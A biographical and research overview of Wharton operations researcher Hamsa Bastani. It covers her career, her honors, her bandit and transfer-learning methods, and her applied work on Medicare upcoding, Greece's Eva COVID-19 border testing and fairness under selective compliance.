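# Hamsa Bastani: career and research

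## Education, appointments and honors

Hamsa Sridhar Bastani is an associate professor of operations, information and decisions at the University of Pennsylvania's business school, the Wharton School. She works in operations research, which uses mathematics and data to improve decisions such as how to allocate tests, medicines or staff. She designs algorithms for such decisions and studies what happens when people and institutions use them. Her best-known projects are a system Greece used in 2020 to choose which travelers to test for COVID-19 at its borders, a tool that helps Sierra Leone's government distribute essential medicines, and an experiment with AI tutors in high school mathematics.

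On her website, Bastani divides her research into methods for learning and deciding from data, studies of how algorithmic advice affects people's judgment and learning, and field work with governments, schools and charities. Some of the field work consists of field experiments, which randomly assign people or groups in real settings to different treatments and compare the results. Her mathematical work on methods came first and grew out of training that began in physics.

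### From optics to operations research

Bastani's first publications were two papers in experimental optics, which she coauthored as H. Sridhar and now lists under "my past life" in *Research (By Topic)*. The first, published in *Optics Express* in 2009, concerned flow cytometry, a technique for examining cells as they stream past a laser. Laboratories often stain the cells with fluorescent dye beforehand, but the 2009 method identified chemicals without dye, by the way their molecules scatter light. The second paper, from 2010, described how to use a single cylindrical lens to make an optical vortex, a beam whose light twists around a dark center.

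Bastani graduated summa cum laude from Harvard in 2012 with a bachelor's degree in physics and mathematics and a master's in physics. She went on to a doctorate in Stanford's Electrical Engineering department.

Bastani's supervisor, Mohsen Bayati, works mainly at Stanford's business school, as a professor of operations, information and technology. *Mohsen Bayati's Curriculum Vitae* also lists a courtesy appointment in electrical engineering since 2013, a doctorate in that subject, and research interests that range from the mathematics of learning to machine learning in health care. A student with a physics and mathematics degree could therefore work on hospitals under him while remaining in an engineering department.

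Bastani's (2017) thesis on hospitals, *Data-driven operations and incentives in healthcare*, started from the gap between US health care spending, which she put at over $2.5 trillion a year, and the quality of care patients get. Ramesh Johari and Stefanos Zenios advised the thesis alongside Bayati. Two of its three chapters deal with pay-for-performance, which ties a hospital's payments to measures of its quality. In one, she uses data to look for the pitfalls of existing schemes. In the other, she uses game theory, the mathematics of strategic behavior, to study how a payer could design better ones.

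The remaining chapter proposes algorithms that choose treatments for individual patients. It addresses the contextual bandit problem, which recurs in much of her later work. In this problem, an algorithm repeatedly picks an action for a case with known features and sees only the result of that action. For example, a commuter with two routes to work knows the weather and the day of the week each morning, takes one route, and learns how long it took, but not how long the other would have taken.

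A commuter who has usually found the highway quicker on dry weekdays might still take the back road one dry Tuesday to see how it does. This is exploration, which means choosing an action to learn about it even though another action currently looks better. Exploring can mean a worse result today, but it may lead to better choices later. If the commuter never explores, a few unlucky early trips on the back road can hide a better route for years. A doctor choosing a dose faces the same kind of choice, with the patient's record in place of the weather, but the patient bears the risk of exploring, and the benefit may go to someone else who arrives next month. Much of Bastani's mathematical work studies how little exploration an algorithm needs.

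After Stanford, she spent a year at IBM Research as a Herman Goldstine postdoctoral fellow, then went to Wharton. IBM Research's *Goldstine Fellowship* lists her among its past fellows under 2017, with operations research as her area.

### At Wharton

*Predicting with Proxies*, which she wrote alone, was one of the first papers she released after her doctorate. It is about transfer learning, which uses data from a related problem to improve predictions where data are scarce. For example, someone new to the commute above could borrow a neighbor's log of travel times. The neighbor leaves an hour earlier, so the times will be off, perhaps badly for one stretch of road, but correcting a decent log takes fewer trips than starting from nothing. The *Hamsa Bastani* page in dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists the preprint under 2018 and the journal version, in *Management Science*, under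 2021.

Wharton promoted Bastani to associate professor sometime after February 2022, when an article on the school's site still listed her as an assistant professor. She also holds a secondary appointment in Statistics and Data Science, according to her Wharton page.

Bastani had the new title by the time the school opened the Wharton Healthcare Analytics Lab, which she co-directs. *New Wharton Healthcare Analytics Lab is bridging the fields of healthcare and data science*, an article in the student newspaper The Daily Pennsylvanian, dates the announcement to October 23, most likely in 2023. Analytics at Wharton, the lab's parent program, named three leaders: Bastani, the health care management professor Marissa King, and Laura Zarrow, an executive director in the program. Ten other faculty members were affiliates at the start.

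Penn Today's *Going head-to-head with the new health care AI revolution* lists four areas in which the lab set out to improve algorithms: resource allocation, workforce well-being, clinical trial practices and health equity. The launch announcement also included treatment and care. On the lab's current page, *Tackling healthcare's most pressing challenges on a global scale*, "AI alignment" has replaced health equity as a heading. In AI safety, that phrase usually refers to getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. The lab uses it mostly to mean removing bias from medical algorithms and checking that they are accurate, so the new heading still covers much of the work on health equity.

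The lab's plans for clinical trials draw on Bastani's theoretical work. In an interview for Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, she described a collaboration with Kevin Volpp's group at Penn, the Center for Health Incentives and Behavioral Economics, which runs trials of ways to change health behavior. Most trials follow a design fixed at the outset. Here, the researchers plan to use data from the center's past trials to give a new trial's predictive model a "warm start", and then to adapt what each participant receives as results come in. The first step is transfer learning, and the second has the structure of a bandit problem.

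The Wharton Healthcare Analytics Lab advertises that its analytics have "touched tens of millions of lives". Only the Greek border project comes near that number, based on a count of the travelers among whom the system allocated a limited supply of tests. This is a loose sense of "touched", since the figure measures how many people passed through a system that used Bastani's algorithm, not how much they benefited.

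Outside the university, Bastani advises Workday, a company that sells software for managing employees and finances. Workday announced its AI Advisory Board on January 21, 2025, with five founding members (Workday, 2025). Toby Stuart of Berkeley chairs it, and the other members are Bastani, Danielle Li and Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT, and Bastani's Penn colleague Duncan Watts. The members research AI and work, and they also serve as what Workday's page for the board calls "strategic advisors" on the company's AI strategy. Bastani's research comes close to the company's business in one paper, written with Jackie Baek and Shihan Chen (2025), which examines what happens when many employers rely on similar algorithms to pick job candidates.

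Her teaching has also moved from optimization toward AI. The Wharton School lists her as teaching Optimization and Analytics, an introduction to the standard tools of operations research with applications such as airline pricing and health care scheduling, and she has taught a doctoral course on data-driven decision-making. A newer course, Managing AI Agents, covers AI systems that carry out tasks across a business rather than only answer questions. Students build simple agents without writing code and then try to break them. They learn to decide when a company should not use an agent, design tests that expose failures early, and add guardrails, which are limits built into an AI tool or its use. For the final project, each team builds a small agent for a business of its choice and must show where human judgment improved the system.

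### Honors

Most of her prizes come from INFORMS, the main professional society for operations research, and its sections. Wharton's list has sixteen entries, nine of them first places. A single paper won four of those nine in 2016.

That paper, *Online Decision-Making with High-Dimensional Covariates*, written with Bayati, is on bandit problems in which each case has a very large number of features. It won the George Nicholson competition for student papers in any area of operations research, the student competition of the Manufacturing and Service Operations Management Society (MSOM), and an IBM prize for student work on services. The fourth award, the Pierskalla, is for the best paper in health care and is not a student prize, so a doctoral student's work competed with that of established researchers.

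She won the Pierskalla twice more. The 2019 award was for a paper with Arielle Anderer and John Silberholz on clinical trials that combine an early signal, such as tumor growth, with the outcome doctors ultimately care about, such as survival. The 2021 award was for the *Nature* paper on the Greek testing system.

The Greek project also won the Wagner Prize, for operations research put into practice, in 2021 with a different paper. *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions* explains how the team designed the system so that officials could understand how it made decisions. That same year, Bastani took first place in the Behavioral Operations Management working paper award, for research on how people behave in operational systems. Her paper with Osbert Bastani and Park Sinchaisri uses machine learning to help people make better sequences of decisions.

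| Year | Award | Result | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Health Applications Society, student paper | First | Hospital billing under pay-for-performance |
| 2016 | Nicholson; MSOM student paper; IBM Service Science student paper; Pierskalla | First in all four | High-dimensional bandits |
| 2018 | Pierskalla | Finalist | Interpreting predictive models |
| 2019 | Pierskalla | First | Clinical trial design |
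| 2019 | Service Science, best paper | Second | Product recommendations |
| 2020 | Public Sector in Operations, best paper | Finalist | Clinical trial design |
| 2021 | Pierskalla | First | Greek border testing, *Nature* paper |
| 2021 | Wagner | First | Greek border testing, design paper |
| 2021 | Behavioral Operations Management, working paper | First | Helping people make sequences of decisions |
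| 2021 | Public Sector in Operations, best paper | Second | Greek border testing, *Nature* paper |
| 2021 | TIMES, working paper | Second | Helping people make sequences of decisions |

The table leaves out two audience awards from a workshop on sustainable operations, in 2019 and 2020. Wharton's page omits a first place that Bastani lists, the 2022 INFORMS Data Mining award for her paper with Sinchaisri. Some of the other honors on her page belong to students who wrote papers with her. Two of these students, Anderer in 2020 and Pia Ramchandani in 2022, won the MSOM competition that she had won as a student.

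### Collaborators

Bayati worked with Bastani mostly in the early years of her career. Besides the prizewinning bandit paper, they wrote with Joel Goh on hospital billing and with Khashayar Khosravi on bandit algorithms that need almost no exploration.

Her most frequent coauthor since then is Osbert Bastani, a computer scientist at Penn. Their earliest joint papers in dblp, from 2017 with Carolyn Kim, propose interpreting an opaque predictive model by extracting a simpler one from it. They have since collaborated in nearly every area of her research, including bandit theory, fairness when people follow an algorithm's advice only some of the time, the Sierra Leone project and the tutoring experiments.

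Other partnerships were each for a single project. Bastani built the Greek testing system with Kimon Drakopoulos and Vishal Gupta, and the three share equal credit, ahead of six other authors, on both of its prizewinning papers. Alp Sungu and the two Bastanis contributed equally to the high school mathematics experiment.

Two doctoral students, Kan Xu and Angel Tsai-Hsuan Chung, have shaped much of Bastani's work. Xu wrote with her mainly on theory. Their joint papers cover how an algorithm can learn across many related bandit problems at once, such as those at different hospitals in a network, and how to apply word meanings learned from large collections of text to small, specialized ones. Chung has worked mostly in the field. She is the first author of the 2026 *Nature* paper on medicines in Sierra Leone, a project that produced its first preprint in 2022. She also led papers on an AI tutor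 for Python courses in Taipei high schools and an AI documentation tool at Somaliland's largest public hospital.

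## Mathematical work on learning and decisions

Bastani's best-known doctoral paper, *Online Decision-Making with High-Dimensional Covariates*, is about choosing a treatment when each patient has many recorded features and only a few of them matter. Bastani and Bayati model this as a contextual bandit problem, in which patients arrive one at a time and an algorithm chooses a treatment for each. Medical records can contain thousands of features, and older bandit algorithms may assign treatments more or less at random until they have seen about as many patients as there are features, which few hospitals could accept.

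### The LASSO Bandit

Bandit algorithms are usually judged by their regret, which compares them with an oracle that already knows how every feature affects the outcome of every treatment and so always picks the treatment with the best expected outcome. The regret on one patient is the expected outcome of the oracle's choice minus that of the algorithm's choice, and cumulative regret adds this up over all patients. The algorithm is learning if this total flattens out, rather than climbing in a straight line as it does when the algorithm keeps making the same mistakes.

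To predict outcomes, Bastani and Bayati use LASSO, a standard variant of linear regression. Ordinary regression gives each feature a weight and picks the weights that minimize the average squared prediction error. LASSO minimizes a different sum:

average squared error + λ × (sum of the absolute values of the weights)

The penalty sets a feature's weight to zero unless the data clearly support it, so a model fit to little data uses few features. A larger λ keeps fewer features in the model. The penalty also introduces some bias, because the remaining weights tend to be too close to zero.

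The algorithm, called the LASSO Bandit, begins with a schedule of forced samples, which are patients who get a preset treatment regardless of their features. With three doses and one patient per dose in each round, the rounds cover patients 1–3, 4–6, 10–12, 22–24 and so on, with the gaps roughly doubling. Of the first 5,000 patients, 33 are forced samples.

For each treatment, the algorithm keeps two LASSO estimates. The forced-sample estimate uses only the few patients who were assigned the treatment by a schedule, regardless of their characteristics, so they are a fair sample. The all-patient estimate uses everyone who has received the treatment. This is far more data, but it is skewed toward patients the algorithm predicted would benefit. For a patient not on the schedule, the algorithm first uses the forced-sample estimates to discard any treatment that looks clearly worse than the best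 one. It then picks the remaining treatment with the highest all-patient estimate.

Suppose a patient needs a starting dose, and higher scores mean better outcomes. The forced-sample estimates are 0.62 for a low dose, 0.70 for a medium dose and 0.45 for a high dose. With a tolerance of 0.10, the algorithm drops the high dose. The all-patient estimates are 0.74, 0.68 and 0.80. The algorithm chooses the low dose because it has already dropped the high dose, whose 0.80 could come from a handful of unusual patients. If the true expected scores are 0.66 for low and 0.71 for medium, this choice adds 0.05 to the regret. The algorithm then uses the patient's outcome to update the all-patient estimate for the low dose only. It also lowers λ as patients accumulate, so its models use few features at first and more later.

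Bastani and Bayati proved that cumulative regret over T patients grows no faster than

s₀² × (log T + log d)²

where d is the number of features and s₀ is the largest number that matter for any one treatment. An earlier bound by Goldenshluger and Zeevi, whose algorithm theirs builds on, grew with d³ log T. Going from 100 features to 10,000 multiplies d³ by a million but only doubles log d. The hard part of the proof was the lopsided data, since the standard guarantees for LASSO assume independent samples. The two showed that LASSO still converges if a constant fraction of the samples are independent, even when nobody knows which ones.

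The proof assumes that outcomes depend linearly on the features and that patients are independent draws from one fixed population. Each treatment must be clearly best for some share of patients or clearly inferior for everyone. Treatments can't be nearly tied for too many patients, and it must be possible, with enough data, to distinguish the features that matter from the rest.

Even when these conditions hold, the bound describes how regret grows and leaves out constants that can be very large. The theorem requires at least 80 forced patients per treatment in every round, but the simulations on artificial data used one, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to the version that did well in them.

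Bastani and Bayati also tested the algorithm on records of patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies up to tenfold between people. Too little can lead to a stroke and too much to internal bleeding. The records include the doses that doctors settled on for 5,528 patients after weeks of adjustment. They could therefore withhold those doses, let the algorithm choose a dose for each patient using 93 features such as age, weight and genetic variants, and check its choice against the doctors' final dose. They compared the algorithm with the usual practice of starting everyone on a medium dose.

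The LASSO Bandit overtook that rule after about 200 patients. One of three rival bandit algorithms needed more than 1,500 patients to do so, and the other two never caught up. The results after 5,000 patients were as follows.

| Dose the patient needed | Share of patients | Correct under the LASSO Bandit | Correct under the medium-dose rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (under 3 mg a day) | 33% | 57% | 0% |
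| Medium (3–7 mg) | 54% | 83% | 100% |
| High (over 7 mg) | 13% | 7% | 0% |

By these figures, the algorithm starts about 65% of patients on the right dose, against 54% under the rule. For every 100 patients, about 20 gain a correct starting dose and 9 lose one. Hardly any of the gain goes to people who need a high dose. The algorithm makes the worst kind of mistake, giving a low dose to someone who needs a high one or the reverse, for about 0.7% of patients.

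The paper describes this as outperforming physicians, which is generous, because the algorithm beat a one-size-fits-all first dose that doctors then adjust. Bastani and Bayati acknowledge that warfarin dosing isn't really a bandit problem, since doctors eventually find the right dose whatever dose they start with. They expect the method to be most useful for decisions like choosing a chemotherapy drug, where nobody learns how the alternatives would have gone, so replaying old records can't test it.

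Later researchers tightened the bound and extended the method. No algorithm can do better than growth in log T, so the square in the original bound left room for improvement. Replacing LASSO's penalty with one that shrinks large weights less reduces the growth in T to log T. The original regret bound also grows faster than linearly with the number of treatments, while the bound in *Doubly-Robust Lasso Bandit* (2019) does not depend on that number. *Online Batch Decision-Making with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2020) extends the approach to choosing for a group of people at once, before any of their results come in. *Minimax Rate-Optimal Algorithms for High-Dimensional Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2025) continues the work on the best achievable rate.

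### When exploration is unnecessary

The LASSO Bandit explores on a fixed schedule, which its authors conceded could be too costly or unethical in medicine. In *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017) study when a greedy algorithm, which always picks the treatment that currently looks best, can learn just as well.

Whether the greedy algorithm learns well depends on how varied the patients are. With two treatments, its current estimates split patients by which treatment looks better for them. If the patients on each side of any possible split still vary in every direction, both treatments keep going to a wide range of people, and the algorithm can use their results to correct its estimates. Bastani and her coauthors call this condition covariate diversity. Formally, it concerns the matrix of expected products of patients' features, with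 everyone on the other side of the split counted as zero. The matrix's smallest eigenvalue measures variation in the direction where the patients on one side vary least, and it must stay above some positive number λ₀ for every split. Under this condition, the greedy algorithm's regret grows with log T, the best possible rate.

The condition holds for some common distributions, including a bell curve with its tails cut off. However, the proof covers only two treatments and assumes no constant term, which is the part of a treatment's benefit that is the same for every patient. With a constant term, a chance run of bad results can make a treatment look worse for every patient, and a greedy algorithm then never tries it again.

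Since users may not know whether their patients are varied enough, Bastani and colleagues designed an algorithm called Greedy-First that checks this as it runs. It starts out greedy. After an initial period, it computes the smallest eigenvalue for the patients who have received each treatment, this time adding up the products of their features instead of averaging them. If a treatment is reaching a varied enough group, this number grows in proportion to t, the number of patients so far. If it falls below λ₀t/4 for any treatment, Greedy-First switches permanently to an algorithm with forced samples. The switch also shows which treatment lacks data, so the people in charge can decide whether to explore it or drop it.

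In 1,000 simulated runs with enough variety, Greedy-First never switched. After the researchers added a constant term, it switched in 69 or 139 runs, depending on the setup, and had the lowest regret of the algorithms they compared. With that term, the purely greedy algorithm did badly on average because it never recovered in the minority of runs where it failed. Bastani and colleagues also cite better results on real data, from a comparison by Bietti, Agarwal and Langford in which a greedy algorithm beat a wide range of alternatives on more than 400 of 524 public datasets.

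On the warfarin records, the purely greedy algorithm made the fewest mistakes but never gave anyone the high dose. Greedy-First detected this, switched to exploring, and scored worse over the patients available. If every wrong dose counts the same, neglecting the minority who need a high dose results in fewer total mistakes until thousands of patients have been treated. A regret bound cannot determine how much mistakes on patients who need the high dose should count, but Bastani and colleagues note that the greedy algorithm would do poorly if those mistakes counted more.

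Hao, Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019) later built the check into the learning rule in *Adaptive Exploration in Linear Contextual Bandit*. Their algorithm detects when the mix of cases allows it to act mostly greedily, and then does so.

### Correcting plentiful data with a little of the right kind

Using data from related sources is another way to spare patients. In *Predicting with Proxies*, Bastani (2018) considers an analyst who has a little "gold" data on the outcome of interest and a lot of "proxy" data on something close to it. For example, a travel site wants to predict hotel bookings but has about ten times as many clicks as bookings. A small hospital wants to predict diabetes among its own patients but can get more records from elsewhere.

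Data scientists told Bastani that they usually average a model trained on gold data with one trained on proxy data, or pool the data and give the gold records extra weight. She proved that, in the worst case, neither method improves on the better of the two models by more than a constant factor.

Her own method has two steps. It fits an ordinary regression to the proxy data, then uses the gold data only to correct the resulting weights. The correction minimizes

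average squared error on the gold data + λ × (sum of the absolute changes to the proxy weights)

so a weight stays where it was unless the gold data give good reason to move it. This works well if the gold and proxy models differ in only s of their d weights. The amount of gold data needed then grows with s² instead of d², apart from logarithmic factors. With 100 features, 3 of which differ, that is 9 against 10,000 before those factors and the constants narrow the gap. The hospital also needs only the other institution's fitted model, not its patient records, which helps where privacy rules prevent sharing.

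Bastani tested the method on hotel searches from Expedia. In small samples of 10,000 search results, it closed half the gap between the best standard method and a model trained on the full data. Clicks and bookings differed mainly on price, because people like looking at expensive hotels but don't book them.

In the diabetes test, she used data on 301 patients from the target hospital and 980 from other providers, and the two-step method again predicted best. The corrections pointed to differences in how staff kept records. The other providers had recorded an obesity diagnosis for 5.6% of patients and the target hospital for 0.9%, although patients' body mass index did not differ significantly. A model trained on the other providers' data that relied on the diagnosis code would therefore have been less accurate for the target hospital's patients.

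The method loses most of its advantage when the proxy is wrong in many small ways. In a simulation where all 100 weights differed, it did only slightly better than pooling the data. It also needs a lot of proxy data, because errors from the proxy model carry over into the correction.

In practice, it may be hard to know which situation applies. Expedia's 2.2 million records let Bastani fit both models accurately and see that few weights differed. A hospital with 301 patients can check whether the corrected model predicts better on patients set aside for testing, but it can't inspect the true differences in the same way. A hospital with enough data to do that wouldn't need to borrow any. Her later work with Xu extends the idea to many related problems at once, and the Sierra Leone project used a multitask model.

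### Clinical trials that use early signals

Researchers running drug trials face a similar choice between slow, reliable data and quick substitutes. The outcome that matters, such as survival, can take years to observe, so regulators sometimes approve drugs based on an earlier sign, called a surrogate outcome. One example is progression-free survival, the time a patient lives without the cancer getting worse. Trials that rely on a surrogate are faster and cheaper, but a drug can slow a tumor's growth without helping patients live longer.

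In *Adaptive Clinical Trial Designs with Surrogates* (2022), Anderer, Bastani and Silberholz propose using both survival and a surrogate outcome, such as tumor results, in the same trial. Researchers first estimate from past trials how closely the surrogate tracks survival. During the new trial, they combine the surrogate results with whatever survival data have come in, and decide whether they know enough to stop. They give early tumor results a lot of weight if the surrogate tracked survival closely in past trials, and wait for survival data if it didn't.

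From simulations on past trials, Anderer and colleagues estimate that the design would cut the cost of metastatic breast cancer trials by 16% compared with existing designs, with the same rates of approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones. This estimate depends on new drugs behaving like old ones. If a drug works in a new way, slower tumor growth may predict survival less well than it did for past drugs, and the trial could stop on misleading evidence. The simulations can't show how often this would happen because they are based on past drugs.

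### Fairness when people follow advice selectively

All of the algorithms above assume that people follow their recommendations. Judges and doctors often don't, and they may follow advice about some people more readily than about others. *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), by Bastani and coauthors including Haosen Ge and Osbert Bastani, shows how this selective compliance can cause a fair algorithm to increase discrimination.

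Suppose a judge decides which offenders can avoid prison. Groups A and B each include 100 people who could safely do so, and the judge, working alone, spares 60 of them in A and 50 in B. An algorithm recommends sparing 70 in each group: everyone the judge would have spared, plus 10 more in A and 20 more in B. The advice alone treats the groups equally. But if the judge accepts the additions only for group A, 70 people are spared in A and 50 in B, which doubles the gap from 10 people to 20.

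Compliance-robust advice prevents this by guaranteeing that the final decisions are at least as fair as the judge's own, whichever parts of the advice the judge follows. The designers therefore don't have to predict how the judge will respond. In this example, the algorithm could endorse the judge's decisions in group A and recommend sparing 10 more people in group B. The gap is then 10 if the judge ignores the advice, zero if the judge follows all of it, and in between if the judge follows only some of it.

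Good advice should also make decisions more accurate. The paper proves that if the human's decisions are slightly less accurate than they could be and not perfectly fair, some compliance-robust advice will improve on them. But this advice may have to be unfair when taken by itself. In the example, suppose the algorithm can reliably identify only 5 more people in group B who don't need prison. Recommending that 60 people in group A and 55 in group B be spared prison narrows the gap and gets 5 more cases right, but it treats the groups unequally. To equalize them, the algorithm could recommend prison for 5 people in group A who don't need it, which cancels the gain in accuracy, or guess at 5 more people in group B and risk sparing someone dangerous.

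In some cases, then, no advice is fair by itself, compliance-robust and more accurate than the human all at once. A rule that requires algorithms to pass a fairness test on their own could block advice that would make actual sentences fairer.

The authors illustrate the method with criminal sentencing records from Virginia, from before and after the state introduced an algorithmic risk assessment. Judges there followed the algorithm's advice selectively, and compliance-robust recommendations led to significantly fairer decisions than a conventionally fair algorithm that ignored this behavior. The authors calculated these gains from past records, and judges might respond differently to the new recommendations. The fairness guarantee would still apply, since it covers every pattern of compliance. However, it is relative to what the judge would have decided alone. Designers have to estimate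 those decisions from past sentences, and they may change once the judge has worked with an algorithm for a while.

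## Health data and government deployments

In her mathematical work, Bastani mostly takes the data as given. Her first large study of health data examined whether hospitals report accurately when their income depends on what they report. Her later projects with the governments of Greece and Sierra Leone required making decisions with records that were sparse, late or missing.

### Infections in hospital billing records

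In October 2008 Medicare, the US government's insurance program mainly for people over 65, stopped paying hospitals to treat certain infections that patients catch during their stay. A hospital can still bill for the same infection if the patient arrived with it, which typically means staff found it within 48 hours. Medicare can't check when each infection began, so it relies on the hospital's claim. Upcoding is inaccurate reporting that gets a hospital paid more or penalized less. A hospital can do this by recording an infection it caused as "present on admission" or by leaving it off the claim.

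In *Evidence of Upcoding in Pay-for-Performance Programs*, Bastani, Goh and Bayati looked for signs of upcoding in about 920,000 hospital stays from 2009 and 2010, drawn from a random 5% sample of Medicare patients. They studied bloodstream infections from tubes placed in large veins and urinary tract infections from catheters.

Since claims don't show where an infection began, the three compared states. Before Medicare changed its policy, 26 states required hospitals to report harmful events to the state, but many asked for little detail. Eight states, including New York and Florida, required at least two of three details that make a false report easier to catch: a number identifying the patient's records, a full description of the event, and its cause. The raw rates per 10,000 stays were as follows.

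| How the hospital reported the infection | Eight strict states | All other states |
|---|---|---|
| Present on admission (paid) | 66 | 85 |
| Acquired in the hospital (unpaid) | 8.6 | 7.8 |

Ordinary differences between hospitals do not easily explain both rows. If hospitals outside the strict states had sicker patients, they should have reported more infections of both kinds. If hospitals in the strict states were better at preventing infections, they should have reported fewer hospital-acquired ones, and if they were better at spotting infections on arrival, they should have reported more infections present on arrival.

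For this argument, Bastani and her coauthors assumed that hospitals in the strict states were at least as good at preventing and spotting infections as hospitals elsewhere. They couldn't measure this directly, but those hospitals had lower death rates from heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, and were slightly more likely to remove urinary catheters promptly after surgery.

A state might also have adopted strict rules because its hospitals had an infection problem. To account for this, the study uses measures of government spending, taxes and labor regulation as instrumental variables, which are factors that influence how strictly a state regulates but shouldn't affect infections in any other way. Richer states may also have better hospitals, but that would reduce hospital-acquired infections there and make the pattern harder to find. After these and other adjustments, hospitals in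 the strict states still reported about 12 fewer infections per 10,000 stays as present on admission, and about 5 more as hospital-acquired.

To estimate upcoding, Bastani and colleagues multiplied the excess rate of present-on-admission reports by the 6.9 million comparable stays a year outside the strict states. The result is 10,817 upcoded infections a year, or 18.5% of those that hospitals there reported as present on admission. The estimate is conservative in assuming no upcoding in the strict states. But it also assumes that patients' claims histories capture every relevant difference in their risk. If patients outside the strict states were sicker in ways the claims don't record, some of the excess would be infections they already had when they were admitted.

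The estimated cost to Medicare, about $200 million a year, is much less certain. About $173 million of it comes from just 1,561 bloodstream infections at an average of $110,800 each, and the 95% confidence interval for that part runs from $2.2 million to $989 million.

The study does not establish whether hospitals upcode on purpose. Staff at one hospital told the researchers that the coders who turn medical records into claims lack medical training and depend on doctors' notes, which are often incomplete. Many hospitals also use billing software that fills in the higher-paying diagnosis, so a coder can upcode just by leaving the default in place.

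Larger penalties for reported infections could backfire, because they increase the reward for misreporting and fall on the hospitals that report accurately. Bastani and colleagues recommend auditing hospitals that report an unusually high ratio of infections present on admission to hospital-acquired ones. They also want Medicare to require the kinds of detail that states with strict reporting rules require. Merely having a state reporting system made no statistically significant difference.

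### Testing travelers at the Greek border

In summer 2020, Greece wanted tourists to return but could test only about one in six arriving households for COVID-19. It originally planned to choose them at random. In *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues (2021) describe Eva, the system Greece used instead. Greece ran Eva at all 40 points of entry from August 6 to November 1 to find infected travelers without symptoms.

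Each household filled in a form at least 24 hours before arrival, giving its country and region of origin, its members' ages and genders, and its date and point of entry. The team left out questions about things such as occupation, which might have helped predict infection but seemed too invasive.

Eva then sorted travelers into groups, starting with one group per country. Once a week, it used LASSO, the regression method in Bastani's doctoral work, to look for regions, ages or genders whose test results differed from those expected for their country. If travelers from Madrid stood out, for example, Eva would split Spain into Madrid and the rest of the country. That summer, it split off only a handful of regions and no age groups or genders.

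The next step was to estimate prevalence, the share of each group that was infected, from the past two weeks of tests. Only about 2 in 1,000 travelers tested positive and some countries sent very few people, so a group's own positive rate could be badly misleading. The team used a method called empirical Bayes, which pulls each group's rate toward the average for all groups:

estimate = (n × group's own rate + S × average rate) / (n + S)

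Here n is the number of people tested in the group, and S, which the method sets from the data, controls how strongly the estimate is pulled toward the average. Suppose S is 200 and the average rate is 0.2%. A country with 1 positive among 50 tests has a rate of 2%, but its estimate is 0.56%. A country with 100 positives among 5,000 tests has the same 2% rate, but its estimate is 1.93% because it has far more tests.

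Eva gave each group a score that rose with its estimated prevalence and the uncertainty of that estimate, then used the scores to allocate each port's tests. Allocating the tests is a bandit problem. Scoring uncertain groups higher produces exploration, since more tests go to those groups, and this helped detect sudden outbreaks in groups that had looked safe.

Laboratories took 24 to 48 hours to return results, and travelers isolated themselves while they waited. Eva also had to assign all of a day's tests at the start of the day because some remote ports had unreliable internet. Under these conditions, a standard bandit algorithm would keep sending tests to an uncertain group until the first results came back, which could waste thousands of tests. Eva instead updated its estimates as soon as it assigned a test, as if the expected result had already arrived. This left the group's estimated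 prevalence unchanged but reduced the uncertainty, so the day's remaining tests went to other groups. Eva used the real results in its next estimates.

#### How many more infections Eva found

To evaluate Eva, the team had to estimate how many infections other rules would have found with the same number of tests at each port. Those rules would have selected different travelers, many of whom were never tested, so the team used inverse propensity weighting, which counts each tested traveler as representing similar travelers who weren't tested.

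Suppose 1,000 people arrive from each of two countries. Eva assigns 400 tests to arrivals from the first, which detect 8 infections, and 100 to arrivals from the second, which detect 1. Each tested person represents 2.5 arrivals from the first country or 10 from the second, so the estimated totals are 20 and 10 infections. Assigning the same 500 tests at random across all 2,000 arrivals would detect a quarter of those 30 infections, or 7.5 on average, compared with 9 under Eva.

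Besides random testing, the team considered three rules that tested travelers in proportion to a published statistic for their country. The table gives the infections each rule would have found as a percentage of those Eva found.

| Rule | Peak season (August 6 to October 1) | October |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 54.1% | 73.4% |
| Cases per capita | 69.0% | 91.5% |
| Deaths per capita | 72.7% | 88.8% |
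| Share of tests that were positive | 79.7% | 87.1% |

In the peak season, Eva found 1.85 times as many infections as random testing would have, and 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as rules based on country statistics. Its advantage shrank in October, when fewer tourists came and Greece could test a larger share of them. The margins of error are roughly 9 to 12 percentage points, about as large as Eva's October lead over those rules.

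These comparisons are reconstructions rather than a field experiment, and they assume the tested travelers were representative of the untested people they stand for. For privacy reasons, the team published ratios instead of the number of infections. With about 5,400 tests a day in peak season and around 2 positives per 1,000, Eva probably found about ten infected travelers a day. The study doesn't measure how many infections this prevented inside Greece.

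In *Reinforcement Learning for Public Health*, Bastani, Drakopoulos and Gupta suggest that country statistics did poorly because they describe people unlike the travelers. People who flew to Greece for a holiday in 2020 were probably younger, wealthier and more willing to take risks than the average person tested in their home country. The statistics also tended to lag behind infections among travelers, most often by nine days.

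The team trained machine learning models on two weeks of these statistics to predict which countries had a prevalence above 0.5% among travelers. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.50 and 0.52. Adding each country's identity raised the score to 0.62. However, the team used Eva's own estimates as the correct answers, so errors in those estimates would also have lowered the scores.

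#### Why the team chose simple methods

Officials also used Eva's estimates to position mobile testing units, direct contact tracing and decide which countries' travelers had to bring a negative test result. They imposed the test requirement on ten countries. Because it cut travel from a country by about 39%, officials made the final decision themselves instead of leaving it to the algorithm. The team estimated that acting early on Eva's warnings kept out additional infected travelers equal to 6.7% of the number caught at the border.

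Decisions like these are hard to defend if nobody can explain the estimates behind them. In *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, the team tested a gradient boosted machine, a popular and usually accurate method whose workings are hard to follow. They trained it on 67,154 records, then retrained it after adding one made-up positive case from one country. The estimate for an unrelated country fell by 81%, from a level above 3% that was high enough to prompt talks about restricting travel from it. The estimate for another unrelated country rose by 504%.

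The team therefore wanted a method in which one more positive case never lowers any group's estimate. They proved that their empirical Bayes method has this property as the number of groups becomes very large. The method also produces a range of uncertainty for each group, which helped in the twice-weekly meetings with Greek officials. Some of the team's partners in Greece at first thought it wasteful to test groups that didn't look especially risky. A chart of the ranges showed them which of these groups might be much riskier than estimated.

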